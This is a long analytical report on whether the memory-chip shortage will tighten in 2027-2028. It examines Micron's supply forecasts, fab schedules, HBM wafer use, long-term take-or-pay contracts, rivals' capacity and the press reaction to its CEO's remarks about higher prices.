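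The memory market could loosen even while data-center demand is growing quickly. Suppose data centers take half of all DRAM bits and other buyers' purchases stay flat. If output grows by 25% in a year, data centers must take 50% more to absorb it. If they take only 30% more, total demand grows by 15%. Unmet demand from the present shortage would absorb the extra output at first, but the market would be loosening, contrary to Mehrotra's forecast.

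Other customers, such as PC and phone makers, could buy some of the surplus memory. Micron expects PC and phone shipments to fall in 2026, possibly by a double-digit percentage, and cheaper memory would help these companies sell more devices. But they would be buying because prices had fallen, so their purchases would not preserve Micron's present margins.

Micron expects the growth in demand to last. On a separate Micron call with analysts in June, an executive cited long-term growth, the need for more and faster memory, and limits on supply as reasons for confidence. The same executive said the company would keep enough cash to invest "through all seasons in the business", which is sensible because Micron has been through several slumps. Vaidyanathan was more cautious than Mehrotra. Asked whether the boom was another memory cycle, he said it would take three years to find out.

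## Why new factories are not expected to close the gap by 2028

Micron expects demand to grow faster than memory makers can raise output, which would tighten the market. In March 2026, it attributed the limits on DRAM supply to too little cleanroom space, long construction times, rapid growth in HBM, the large wafer area that HBM needs, and smaller gains from each new manufacturing process. The cleanroom shortage limits how many wafers makers can process, while HBM and the smaller process gains limit how many bits they get from each wafer.

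### Expected growth in shipments

Micron expects industry-wide DRAM bit shipments to grow by a percentage in the low twenties in both 2027 and 2028, according to 杨 (2026) in *美光Q4营收增近四倍、Q1指引超预期，但毛利率指引逊色，盘后先涨后跌*. Its forecast of mid-twenties growth for NAND is also for the whole industry. In 2026 Micron expected its own DRAM supply to grow about as fast as the industry's and its own NAND supply to grow more slowly, 华尔街见闻 reported.

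During a shortage, memory makers sell nearly everything they can produce, so a forecast of shipments is in effect a forecast of supply. Growth of 22% a year would make DRAM output 49% higher in 2028 than in 2026. That annual rate is lower than the mid-20s percentage growth Micron expects for 2026, so Micron is predicting that DRAM growth will slow slightly just as the first of the new plants open.

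Micron's supply forecasts for 2026 turned out too low. In March it expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the low twenties that year, slightly more than it had forecast before. The forecast rose to the low to mid-twenties by June, according to a summary by Dolphin Research, and to the mid-twenties by September. No large new Micron fab opened in those months, so the extra output probably came from existing plants. Micron had said in December 2025 that it was trying to maximise output from its existing factories. A similar surprise in 2027 would add perhaps three percentage points to supply growth.

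### From an empty site to memory on sale

To build a fab, contractors prepare the ground, bring in power and water, put up the shell, and then fit out the cleanroom with air filters, floors that damp vibration, and pipes for gases and chemicals. Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026 and expects the first wafers there in 2030. Its new NAND fab in Singapore should take less time, about two and a half years from groundbreaking to first wafers, and its Hiroshima extension should take a little over two years. Both are on sites where Micron already makes chips. In June, Mehrotra said that shortages of labour and energy infrastructure were slowing new plants, 华尔街见闻 reported.

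Engineers then have to connect and calibrate hundreds of machines, some of which have long waiting lists. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. Micron has signed a multi-year agreement with ASML for EUV machines, which it needs for its next DRAM process.

The first wafers take months to pass through hundreds of processing steps. Many of the early chips fail, and engineers adjust the machines until the yield improves. Large customers also test samples from a new plant in their own equipment before they accept deliveries, a step called qualification. It makes sense for the maker to fill the rest of the floor with tools and run the plant at full volume only after the yield has improved and customers have qualified the chips.

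Micron's announced dates usually refer to a plant's first wafers, which come well before the plant adds much to supply. Mehrotra said in the September remarks that Swain quoted that output from new fabs "gradually becomes more meaningful starting a few quarters after initial output".

A hypothetical fab illustrates the effect of those quarters. It produces its first wafers in July 2027, and customers take two quarters to qualify the chips. Shipments then rise in equal steps for six quarters until the fab reaches full output. It ships nothing in 2027, 42% of a full year's output in 2028 and 96% in 2029. If the fab eventually adds 10% to its owner's output, it adds about 4% in 2028.

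Micron has avoided some of this delay by buying a finished building. In March 2026 it completed the purchase of a site at Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip. MarketBeat reported the price as $1.8 billion. Micron expects meaningful shipments from the existing fab by mid-2027, about 15 months after it took over. Even with a finished building, a maker needs more than a year to install tools, qualify products and raise output. A company that decided in December 2026 to buy a similar site could not expect much output from it before 2028, and few such sites are available.

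### Smaller gains from each new process

Makers can also raise output by converting existing fabs to a newer manufacturing process, or node, which fits more bits on each wafer. These conversions once provided much of the industry's growth. In February 2026 Murphy said that converting fabs was "less efficient than it used to be", according to MarketBeat.

DRAM is hard to shrink because each cell must still store enough charge for the chip to tell a 1 from a 0. As the cell gets narrower, the part that holds the charge must be taller and thinner, which makes it harder to produce. NAND makers add bits mainly by stacking more layers of cells, and each extra layer takes time to deposit and etch.

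Newer processes also tend to need more steps, and so more machines per wafer. If a fab is already full, the extra machines displace others. For example, if a new node puts 30% more bits on each wafer but the fab can process 10% fewer wafers, bit output rises by only 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). To process as many wafers as before, the maker needs more cleanroom space. Micron is extending its Hiroshima plant to support the move to newer nodes, so the additional floor space will not add wafers in proportion to its size.

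The timing of Micron's next node conversion may also hold back growth in 2027. Its current DRAM node, 1-gamma, was to be the main source of its DRAM bit growth in 2026, and in March the company expected the node to account for most of its DRAM bits by the middle of that year. The next DRAM node and the next generation of NAND will start ramping up only in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026), so most of their benefit should come in 2028 and later. Samsung and SK Hynix convert their fabs on their own schedules, so Micron's timing need not affect the whole industry.

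### The wafers that HBM uses

The trade ratio is Micron's name for how much more wafer capacity HBM takes per bit than conventional DRAM. Bhatia put it at more than three in May 2026. He also said that it rises with each generation of HBM, S&P Global reported. The next generation, HBM4E, will go into volume production in 2027, so the ratio is likely to rise during the forecast period.

HBM uses more silicon partly because each chip needs room for thousands of vertical connections and the circuits that drive them. Stacking adds losses, since one bad chip or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of working, only about 89% of the stacks will work. Later generations have more connections, and taller stacks are more likely to fail.

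Total output grows more slowly when makers shift wafers to HBM, because an HBM wafer produces fewer bits than an ordinary one. For example, if the industry used a hypothetical 20% of its DRAM wafers for HBM in one year and 30% in the next, and each HBM wafer produced a third as many bits as an ordinary one, the average wafer would produce about 8% fewer bits in the second year. To raise total shipments by 22%, makers would need a 32% gain from extra wafers and better processes combined.

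In this example, the supply of conventional DRAM grows by only 16%, more slowly than total DRAM supply, while HBM shipments nearly double. A PC maker could therefore find memory scarcer even if total DRAM supply grew at the rate Micron expects.

Because of the trade ratio, a maker that moved a wafer from HBM back to server modules would get more than three times as many bits from it, without building anything. Makers had a reason to do this in 2026, when conventional DRAM earned higher margins than HBM. But Micron has already agreed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM, and it has chosen not to pursue the higher margin. Its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said on the June analyst call that Micron aims to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of DRAM as a whole. If HBM demand grows fastest, Micron would have to give HBM a larger part of its wafers to meet that aim. A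 slump in sales of AI processors would free those wafers for other products, and supplies of conventional DRAM could then recover much faster than new fabs would allow.

### Micron's plants

Mehrotra updated the dates for Micron's main projects on the September call. This table gives the latest date for each project and any earlier dates that differ.

| Site | Purpose | Latest date | Earlier date |
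|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, first fab | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 | Second half of 2027 |
| Idaho, second fab | DRAM | First wafers at the end of 2028 | |
| Tongluo, Taiwan, existing fab | DRAM | Meaningful shipments by mid-2027 | End of 2027 into 2028 |
| Hiroshima, Japan, extension | DRAM, for newer processes | First output at the end of 2028 | |
| Singapore, new fab | NAND | First wafers in the second half of 2028 | |
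| Singapore, packaging plant | Assembly of HBM stacks | First output in early 2027 | During 2027 |
| New York, first fab | DRAM | First wafers in 2030 | |

Every date that has changed is now earlier. The previous date for Idaho comes from Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Murphy gave the first estimate for Tongluo in February 2026. A month later, Micron expected meaningful shipments from there in fiscal 2028, which starts in September 2027, and by June it had brought them forward by about a quarter. These changes of a few months each add some supply in late 2027 and 2028 but do not bring any of the later plants into the forecast period.

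EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) reports that Micron will move equipment into its new Hiroshima building in the second half of 2028 and then raise capacity in phases. The building can produce memory by the end of that year only if the machines arrive early in that half and installation goes smoothly, and even then it will add very little to supply in 2028.

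Only Tongluo and the first Idaho fab can add much DRAM before 2029. Tongluo should help first, since its date is for shipments rather than first wafers. Dolphin Research puts the existing site at 300,000 square feet (about 28,000 square metres). Micron is building a second cleanroom of similar size there, suitable for EUV machines, but construction began only in 2026. The first Idaho fab should add significant output during 2028, a few quarters after its first wafers. The second Idaho fab will do so in 2029, and New York in the early 2030s.

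The packaging plant in Singapore will open sooner, but it will stack finished DRAM chips into HBM rather than make memory cells. If it removes a bottleneck in HBM assembly, Micron will be able to use more wafers for HBM, leaving fewer for other products.

### What Micron is spending

Micron plans capital spending of about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, which would bring the year's total above $50 billion. In March it forecast slightly more than $25 billion for all of fiscal 2026. Analysts had expected $22.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). Micron's capital spending, calculated as operating cash flow minus free cash flow, rose from $5.0 billion in the winter quarter to about $10.8 billion in the summer quarter.

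Micron did not say what share of its total spending will go into buildings, but most of the increase will. If spending rises by about $25 billion, to just over $50 billion, the additional construction alone would account for at least roughly a quarter of the year's budget. What Micron was already spending on buildings in fiscal 2026 would raise that share. The estimate fits the company's forecast in March that construction spending would rise by more than $10 billion in fiscal 2027.

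The planned spending will add less to supply in 2027 and 2028 than its size suggests, because money spent on buildings produces no memory until the tools arrive. Once Micron has built a cleanroom, it can order machines quickly if demand is strong or leave the room empty if it isn't. In March Micron said it would adjust its supply plans to the market and to customer demand. The opening dates therefore depend partly on the shortage continuing. If demand weakened in 2027, Micron could slow the Idaho fab and prevent part of the resulting surplus, although its rivals might not do the same.

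### The arithmetic of the gap

The share of demand that makers cannot meet is:

unmet share = 1 − supply ÷ demand

Mehrotra said in August that data centers wanted about 50% more memory than Micron could ship. At that ratio, if supply in 2026 is 100, demand is 150 and 33% of it (50 of 150) is unmet. If supply then grows by 22% a year and demand by 30%, supply reaches 122 in 2027 against demand of 195, and 149 in 2028 against 254. The unmet share rises to 37% in 2027 and 41% in 2028.

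These numbers are illustrative. Micron has forecast the growth in supply, but the 30% for demand is an assumption, and the starting gap comes from one company's account of one group of customers. Other starting points and growth rates give different results:

| Demand in 2026 (supply = 100) | Yearly growth in demand | Unmet in 2026 | Unmet in 2027 | Unmet in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30% | 33% | 37% | 41% |
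| 150 | 22% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 150 | 15% | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| 110 | 30% | 9% | 15% | 20% |
| 110 | 15% | 9% | 4% | None; 2% surplus |

Mehrotra's forecast holds only if demand grows faster than supply, whatever the size of the gap in 2026. If supply grows by 22% a year and demand by 15%, the market loosens each year, and the forecast of a much tighter market is wrong even if a quarter of demand is still unmet in 2028.

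How long the shortage can last depends partly on the size of the starting gap. If buyers really wanted 150 in 2026, supply would reach 149 two years later, so makers could catch up by 2028 only if demand stopped growing. If some of the 150 came from inflated or duplicate orders and true demand was 110, ordinary supply growth could end the shortage within two years.

Micron's statements about the gap vary a good deal. In December 2025 Mehrotra said the company could meet only half to two-thirds of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*. His August remark implied two-thirds for data centers. In November 2026 Kota Nosaka, who heads Micron's Japanese business, said customers were getting about half of the DRAM they asked for, EconoTimes reported. Nosaka was talking about DRAM customers generally, so his lower figure doesn't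 show that the shortage suddenly worsened. All three figures compare supply with customers' requests, which may be inflated. They suggest a large gap throughout the year but don't show how fast it was changing.

An error of three percentage points in Micron's supply forecast, about the size of the error in 2026, would matter only if demand were growing not much faster than supply. If supply grew by 25% a year, the rate Micron expects for DRAM in 2026, and demand grew by 30%, the unmet share of demand would rise from 33% to 38% by 2028. If demand also grew by 25%, the unmet share would stay at 33%.

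### What rivals are adding

Micron's figures for the industry include its estimate of what Samsung, SK Hynix and the Chinese makers will produce, so their plans to build factories do not by themselves contradict the forecast. For extra supply to prove the forecast wrong, these companies would have to produce considerably more than Micron assumes, or produce it sooner.

Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, resumed construction of a fifth line at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, in November 2025 and aimed to start operating it in 2028. A new line takes time to ramp up, so it will add more supply in 2029 than in 2028. Samsung could add output sooner by equipping unused space in its fourth line there or by converting older lines.

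SK Hynix is adding space earlier. It opened the cleanroom of its M15X fab in Cheongju in autumn 2025. M15X is already a source of growth, but its focus on HBM limits how many bits it adds. As of January 2026, SK Hynix planned to open the first fab at Yongin, a much larger site, in February 2027, three months ahead of its previous schedule. Yongin could then add a useful amount of supply in 2028.

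Samsung and SK Hynix together take about two-thirds of DRAM revenue. If that is also roughly their share of output, and other makers' output grows by 22% a year, the two companies would have to increase theirs by about 34% a year to raise the industry's growth to 30%. They would then ship 80% more DRAM in 2028 than in 2026, compared with 49% more if they grew by 22% a year. Their new lines alone are unlikely to add that much in two years, since most of the space opens in 2027 or later, but a large shift of wafers away from HBM could.

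CXMT is starting from a smaller base but could grow faster. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in a year, but that overstates the growth in its output because it sells mainly conventional DRAM, whose price rose faster than that of HBM. In December 2025 it applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in a Shanghai share offering, largely to upgrade its production lines and technology. That is a sixth of what Micron plans to spend in six months, though CXMT also has its own profits and support from Chinese local governments.

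If CXMT makes 9% of the world's DRAM and doubles its output in 2027 while every other maker grows by 22%, the industry's output would grow by 29%. If CXMT doubled its output again in 2028, the industry would grow by 33% that year. With demand growing by 30% a year, the unmet share of demand in 2028 would be about 32%, slightly less than the 33% of 2026. Two doublings in a row would therefore make Mehrotra's forecast wrong, even on a generous assumption about demand.

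That would be an unusually fast expansion. Like other memory makers, CXMT needs cleanrooms and tools, and export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines and make some other equipment hard to get. American cloud companies are also unlikely to buy much of its memory, but they could benefit indirectly. If Chinese phone and PC makers buy from CXMT, Samsung and Micron can sell more of their own chips to data centers.

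YMTC (Yangtze Memory) makes NAND, the other type of memory in the forecast. In September 2025 it set up a company with capital of 20.7 billion yuan (about $3 billion) to build the third phase of its plant in Wuhan. Some NAND makers have been converting cleanroom space to DRAM, as Micron noted in March. Conversion is quicker than building and eases the DRAM shortage, but it reduces NAND output. New Chinese production could replace some of that lost output, but it would have to come on top of the mid-twenties percent growth in supply that Micron already expects and considers too little.

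The planned factories are more likely to prove the forecast wrong for 2028 than for 2027. By December 2026 it was too late for any new project to add much supply in 2027, and makers could only speed up work already under way. Tongluo, the first Idaho fab and Yongin should all be ramping up production in 2028. Mehrotra said in June that he expected the industry's supply to improve gradually in 2028. EconoTimes reported that Scott DeBoer, Micron's chief technology officer, said in October that supply and demand might stay out of balance for the next two years, which would extend the shortage only to the autumn of 2028.

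If supply improves only late in 2028, the year as a whole might still be tighter than 2026. Memory makers face a greater risk of oversupply in 2029, when the second Idaho fab, Hiroshima, the Singapore NAND fab and Samsung's fifth line at Pyeongtaek are all due to be raising output.

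## How most of Micron's 2027 output came to be booked

If too many memory plants open at once in 2028 and 2029, Micron could have trouble selling its chips at a good price. It has been signing customers in advance, partly so that it can build new plants with more confidence. By September 2026, customers had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. Mehrotra didn't break down that figure, but Micron's other disclosures allow a rough breakdown.

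### What "committed" covers

The firmest bookings are under Micron's 26 SCAs, which are multi-year take-or-pay contracts. Micron expects them to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, according to 华尔街见闻's translation of the September call. The contracts' share of output seems to be close to their share of revenue. In June, Micron said its first 16 SCAs covered roughly 20% of its DRAM volume, a third of its NAND volume and about 25% of its revenue.

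Micron's agreements for most of its 2027 HBM also count toward its booked output. Murphy told analysts on Micron's second June call that the worldwide HBM market would easily pass $100 billion in 2027. If Micron takes about a fifth of that, in line with its share of DRAM, its HBM would bring in a little over $20 billion, or about 8% of a year's revenue at the rate Micron forecast for the autumn. Even if higher prices raised the market to $150 billion, HBM would bring in only about 13% of that revenue.

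SCAs and HBM deals together therefore account for perhaps 45 of the 75 percentage points, minus some overlap because some SCAs include HBM. The other 30 points or so are presumably annual supply agreements and looser promises. The estimate is rough, since the SCA share is an average for the years to 2030 and could be higher in 2027. But it suggests that only about half of the committed output is under multi-year take-or-pay contracts.

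In November, Mehrotra described 75% of the 2027 output as already sold (권, 2026, *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속*). "Sold" is too strong, because Micron had yet to make most of those chips and earns revenue only when it delivers them. He also gave the same number of SCAs as in September, so his remarks are not evidence of further bookings.

### The terms of an SCA

SCAs generally run for five years, from 2026 through 2030, although those with car-industry customers usually last three. Each sets a take-or-pay volume for every year, and Sadana told analysts in June that the contracts have no provision for customers to cancel.

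Most of the largest SCAs also set a price ceiling and floor. Micron and the customer negotiate the price within those limits every quarter, according to market conditions. In the large agreements announced in June, the ceiling for existing products was generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron can charge more for newer products, such as the next generation of HBM. Some SCAs fix the price, and others let it follow the market without limits.

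Suppose a contract has a floor of $6 and a ceiling of $12, and the buyer has promised to take a million units a year:

| Market price | Contract price | Yearly bill | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $12 | $12 million | $3 million less |
| $10 | $10 | $10 million | The same |
| $4 | $6 | $6 million | $2 million more |

A take-or-pay contract makes a slump more expensive for the buyer. If the market price is $4 and the buyer needs only 600,000 units, it still owes $6 million. That comes to $10 for each unit it uses, unless it can resell the rest. Without the contract, it would have paid $2.4 million.

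The ceilings have probably saved customers money already. If market prices rose by 15% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 12% in the fourth, a customer capped at the second-quarter price would be paying about 22% less than the market. The first increase is close to the rise in Micron's average DRAM price over the summer, and the second is close to TrendForce's forecast for the autumn.

Micron accepted such a ceiling, giving up some of the gains from a longer shortage, in return for a price floor and guaranteed volumes. This suggests that in the spring of 2026 it took the risk of a later fall in prices seriously, since a seller who was certain that prices would climb until the end of 2028 would have little reason to agree to those terms. Micron now asks for higher prices in new SCA negotiations, so it may have become more confident since then.

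### The deposits

Customers have also backed their SCAs with $32 billion in financial guarantees, mostly cash. In June, when the total was $22 billion, about $18 billion was cash and the rest was letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer does not.

The cash is a deposit, not an advance payment for memory. Micron can spend it but must return it on an agreed schedule, mostly during the second half of the contract. The company counts the deposits as financing, so they do not add to revenue or free cash flow. If a customer fails to buy the agreed volume, Micron can deduct from the deposit, and the customer remains liable for the rest.

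The guarantees equal about a fifth of the minimum that customers have promised to pay. In the example above, that minimum is $30 million over five years, so a deposit of a fifth would be $6 million. If the market price fell to $4 with three years left, staying in the contract would cost the buyer $6 million more than buying elsewhere, as much as the whole deposit. At $3, it would cost $9 million more.

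In a deep slump, therefore, the deposit might not be enough to keep a buyer in the contract, and Micron would have to rely on its legal claim to the rest of the money. The deposit also shrinks as Micron repays it. The second half of a contract that runs from 2026 to 2030 begins in mid-2028, shortly before several new fabs are due to raise output.

### From 16 agreements to 26

The SCAs grew quickly over the summer of 2026:

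| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum contracted revenue still to come | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Customers' financial guarantees | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Expected share of Micron's revenue | About 25% | More than 35% |
| Latest end date | 2030 | 2031 |

About $95 billion of the June total came from contracts that Micron signed in the four weeks after 28 May. The SCAs it had signed by that date guaranteed just over $5 billion, because they were mainly smaller agreements with automotive customers. By September some customers wanted assured supplies beyond 2030, and Micron had signed new SCAs that ran to 2031 and extended two existing ones by a year.

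Micron did not name the customers on its June calls. It said that four of the first 16 were very large, three were medium-sized, and the other nine were smaller companies in the car industry. Fortune described the four largest as hyperscalers, the operators of the biggest cloud data centers. Micron said only that some hyperscalers had signed and that its SCA customers came from the data-center, consumer and automotive markets, so a phone or PC maker could be among the four.

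Mehrotra did not classify the ten later agreements in his September remarks. They can't all be with small companies, because minimum contracted revenue rose by about $50 billion over the summer, an average of $5 billion per new agreement, though part of the increase may have come from the two extensions.

### Why $150 billion is only 2.4 quarters of revenue

The $150 billion is Micron's remaining performance obligations (RPO), the accounting measure of contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Li (2026), in *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*, used the June figure in a headline about "US$100 billion customer deals". But RPO is the least that customers must pay under these contracts, and Micron expects to receive much more. For each SCA with a fixed price or a floor, the calculation is:

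RPO = remaining minimum volume × minimum price

At the start of the five-year contract in the example, RPO would be $30 million. If the market price stayed above $12 throughout, the buyer would pay $60 million. An SCA whose price follows the market with no floor adds nothing to RPO, however much memory the customer has promised to buy. In June, the RPO total covered 14 of the 16 agreements.

Even $150 billion is modest compared with Micron's present sales. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the autumn quarter, 24/7 Wall St. reported. At that rate, the guaranteed amount equals about 2.4 quarters of revenue or, spread to the end of 2030, about $35 billion a year, which is 14% of annual revenue. In June, Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, had similarly noted that $100 billion over five years was far below Micron's current sales. Mehrotra replied that the contracts would bring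 in much more than the minimum.

Micron expects SCAs to bring in more than 35% of its revenue but can guarantee only 14% of its revenue, partly because a quarter of the expected SCA revenue comes from contracts that follow the market price. The remaining SCAs, which have a fixed price or price limits, cover about 26% of Micron's revenue. In June, Micron was aiming for about 40% of its revenue under contracts with a fixed price or price limits, and at least half under SCAs of any kind.

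The other reason is that RPO uses minimum prices. If Micron's total revenue stayed at the autumn rate until the end of 2030, the contracts with price terms would bring in about $275 billion. With an RPO of $150 billion, the average minimum price would be about 55% of the price Micron expects to receive. The true figure could be quite different, since Micron has not forecast its revenue that far ahead.

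The estimate fits what Micron has said about its margins. Mehrotra told analysts in June that the price floors customers had agreed to would give the company a gross margin well above the peak of any earlier boom. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, put the previous peak in the low 60s as a percentage of revenue. Memory that Micron sold for $100 in the summer of 2026 cost about $13 to make. At $55 the gross margin would still be 76%, so even in a glut Micron would earn a higher margin than at its previous peak, unless its costs rose steeply. At the 2026 cost, the price would have to fall to about $34 before the margin dropped to 62%.

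### Whether the contracts would survive a slump

Micron's earlier long-term agreements lasted about a year, 권 reported. A buyer that signed when prices peaked could therefore soon negotiate a cheaper deal. The agreements did not protect Micron from the last slump, when its annual revenue fell from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. Revenue could fall without customers breaking their contracts, because agreements could expire or leave the price open.

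The SCAs are stronger in that they last longer, and most of them set a minimum price and require a deposit.

At a conference in Austin on 18 November, the moderator asked Mehrotra what would happen if demand for AI chips fell by 10–15% in 2029 and a customer threatened to stop doing business with Micron unless it could leave its contract. Mehrotra answered that the payment obligations were strong and that he did not believe customers could get out of them. He said customers' executives and purchasing departments had signed after careful discussion.

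The moderator was asking about bargaining power, and that answer, though good, is about the law. A cloud company that buys billions of dollars of memory a year will still be an important customer in 2031. Micron might lower the price or postpone deliveries rather than sue such a customer and lose its later orders to Samsung. The contract would still help, since Micron would start the negotiation with a legal claim and part of the customer's cash.

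Even if every customer paid in full, the SCAs would only soften a slump. Suppose 26% of Micron's revenue is covered by price floors at 55% of current prices, the rest has no floor, and volumes stay the same. If market prices fell by 70%, revenue would drop by about 63%. Customers would probably cut their purchases outside the contracts first, so revenue would fall further.

The agreements could also contribute to a glut. Micron says that committed volumes give it more confidence to invest in new capacity. 권 reported that Samsung and SK Hynix are also signing more long-term contracts, which could give them the same confidence. If the three companies together built too much capacity, prices would fall for memory sold without a price floor.

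### What the bookings say about 2027 and 2028

Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than requests for more supply. Sadana said the SCAs contain smaller volumes than customers wanted, so Micron had no need to press customers to take more.

A cloud company might reasonably sign an SCA even if it thought a tighter market was only a moderate risk, because the price ceiling works as insurance. An empty data center costs far more than paying slightly too much for memory for a few years. Most SCAs also run for years beyond 2028, so they are mainly evidence that customers expect to need a lot of memory throughout the decade.

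The 75% figure would be more useful if Mehrotra had said what share of 2026 output Micron had committed by September 2025. An increase from, say, 50% would suggest either that customers were more worried about supply or that Micron was keener to sign them up. Without that comparison, the figure shows that demand for 2027 is strong but not that the market will be tighter than in 2026.

### Buyers without a contract

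Contracts change which buyers go short of memory, but they do not reduce the total supply. Suppose makers can produce 100 units and buyers want 140. If everyone received the same proportion, each buyer would get 71% of what it wanted. Now suppose some buyers, who want 85 units between them, have contracts for 75, or 88% of what they want. The others want 55 units and must compete for the remaining 25, so together they get only 45% of what they want.

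Buyers without contracts also bear the effect of any change in output. If production falls 5%, from 100 units to 95, the contracted buyers still take 75, which leaves 20 for the rest instead of 25, a fifth less. Prices outside the contracts could therefore swing more sharply than before.

Micron considers more than price when it sells the output that is left. Sadana said in June that the company tries to limit shortages for makers of cars, medical equipment and defence systems, because a missing memory chip can hold up a much more valuable product. Some other customers were receiving only a fraction of what they asked for. A small electronics company with no SCA and no such priority is probably in the weakest position.

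Buyers without contracts would also benefit first if supply improved. In the same example, a 5% rise in output would give them 20% more memory if contracted buyers took no more than their agreed 75 units. Contracted buyers that had ordered too much might also resell some of it. Supply on the open market could therefore improve while Micron still reported that it had committed most of its output.

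## The "much higher prices" remark and the criticism of it

On the September call, Mehrotra told analysts that customers who had already signed contracts would pay much higher prices in 2027 than in 2026. The remark caused offence, and within two days several news sites reported that he was celebrating. Buyers without a contract also risk paying more in 2027.

### What the words referred to

Reports differed on which memory the remark covered. In Ehsan's fuller quotation, Mehrotra was talking about HBM, much of which had sold out for 2027 at prices "much higher than 2026". *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* (2026), from the video game news site VGC, applied the phrase to most of the memory Micron expects to make in 2027.

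The HBM reading fits better with Mehrotra's other remarks that day. In his script, as translated by 华尔街见闻, he compares 2027 prices with the previous year's only for HBM. He also says that Micron is asking for higher prices in SCA negotiations that involve new pricing, which excludes prices customers had already agreed to. The less formal wording Ehsan quoted probably came from an answer to an analyst.

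The contracts also make the wider reading doubtful. In the large SCAs that Micron announced in June, the price ceiling for existing products is generally the market price of the second quarter of 2026. Because DRAM prices rose steeply during the year, that was roughly the 2026 average. Customers with that ceiling will therefore pay at most about that much for the same products in 2027. "Much higher prices" can describe HBM, newer products and memory sold without a ceiling, but probably not all the output that Micron has committed.

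The difference matters to people who buy consoles and PCs, because these machines do not use HBM. A higher HBM price affects these buyers only indirectly. It narrows the profit gap between HBM and conventional DRAM, so makers have less reason to move wafers back to conventional DRAM.

Micron was raising its other prices too. Murphy said on the call that in the summer quarter, the company's average DRAM price rose by a high-teens percentage and its average NAND price by about 30%. If the DRAM increase was 18% and NAND was a quarter of revenue, Micron would have taken in about $45 billion at spring prices instead of $54.2 billion. That quarter's increases therefore added about $9 billion in revenue, nearly all of it profit.

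### Whether Mehrotra "celebrated"

The verb "celebrates" came from The Register, a technology news site, whose headline of 1 October said that Micron's chief executive "celebrates 'much higher prices'". VGC used the same verb the next day and credited The Register for its quotations. So did Heather (2026), in *RAM shortages to worsen and drive 'much higher prices' in 2027*, on the fan site Nintendo Wire. Heather's headline had Mehrotra celebrating the worsening shortage as well as the prices. The three headlines reflect one journalist's judgment, which the other two outlets repeated. Swain and Slashdot, among others, covered the same call without using the verb.

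Mehrotra said that prices were higher and by roughly how much, which investors on an earnings call need to know. His quoted words express no pleasure at the prices. In the script, the HBM price increase is one clause in a passage about HBM shipments and products.

He did celebrate the results. In a statement that day, which 24/7 Wall St. published, he praised a record year and predicted a stronger one without mentioning prices. In the script he thanked Micron's employees, announced larger bonuses for all of them, and said that AI had given the company the most compelling opportunity in its history. Most of the revenue growth came from higher prices, so a reader could fairly infer that he was celebrating what those prices had done for Micron, but the headlines presented that inference as a description of how he spoke.

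### Dearer consoles, phones and PCs

The headlines drew attention because people were already paying more for electronics. VGC listed price increases by companies its readers buy from. On the same day in the summer of 2026, Microsoft raised Xbox prices by $100–150 and Apple raised prices across its products. Sony and Nintendo had also raised their hardware prices. Valve said its original price goal for the Steam Machine, a small gaming PC, was "no longer viable" and that the machine would cost more than $1,000.

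Memory alone could account for an increase as large as Microsoft's. The Xbox Series X has 16 gigabytes of DRAM, which would cost about $243 at Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter of 2026. At the average price a year earlier, it would have cost about $65. The difference of nearly $180 is more than Microsoft added to the console's price, even without counting flash storage. Microsoft may have paid less than the average or absorbed part of the cost.

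The shortage does not account for every price increase. Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro cost $900 by October 2026, up from $700 at its launch in 2024. Sony added the first $50 in August 2025, before the shortage took hold, so the shortage can account for at most the other $150.

For phones, Sohail (2026), in *Micron CEO Takes Another Jab At Apple In Latest Interview*, cited an estimate of what Apple pays for its parts:

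| Part | Earlier price | Mid-2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 gigabytes of low-power DRAM | $39 | $145 |
| 256 gigabytes of NAND | $13 | $51 |
| Both | $52 | $196 |

The two parts together cost 3.8 times as much as before, an extra $144 per phone. That increase is serious even for an expensive phone. A company that sells phones for $200 could not absorb it and would have to fit less memory, raise the price steeply or drop the model.

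Sales forecasts suggest that sales of cheaper devices are falling most. Micron expected PC and phone revenue to grow in 2026 even as unit sales fell, because demand for high-end models was strong. If unit sales fall by 10% and revenue still rises, the average price must rise by more than 11%. IDC's June forecast of a 17% rise in the average PC price is consistent with that. A 17% rise would add $136 to the price of an $800 PC, though part of the rise in the average comes from people buying better machines rather than paying more for the same one.

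Device makers are bearing some of the cost. In *Memory shortage drives long-term uptrend as Apple hikes prices*, Liu (2026) expected them to face thinner margins and weaker demand, and said that phones, PCs and tablets might stay expensive through 2027. Neil Shah of Counterpoint told Swain that businesses would have to choose carefully which equipment to replace and which to keep longer.

### Micron's margins and the end of Crucial

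Micron charges more because buyers are competing for a limited supply. Higher costs do not explain the increase, since Micron's gross margin on sales to phone and PC makers was 90%.

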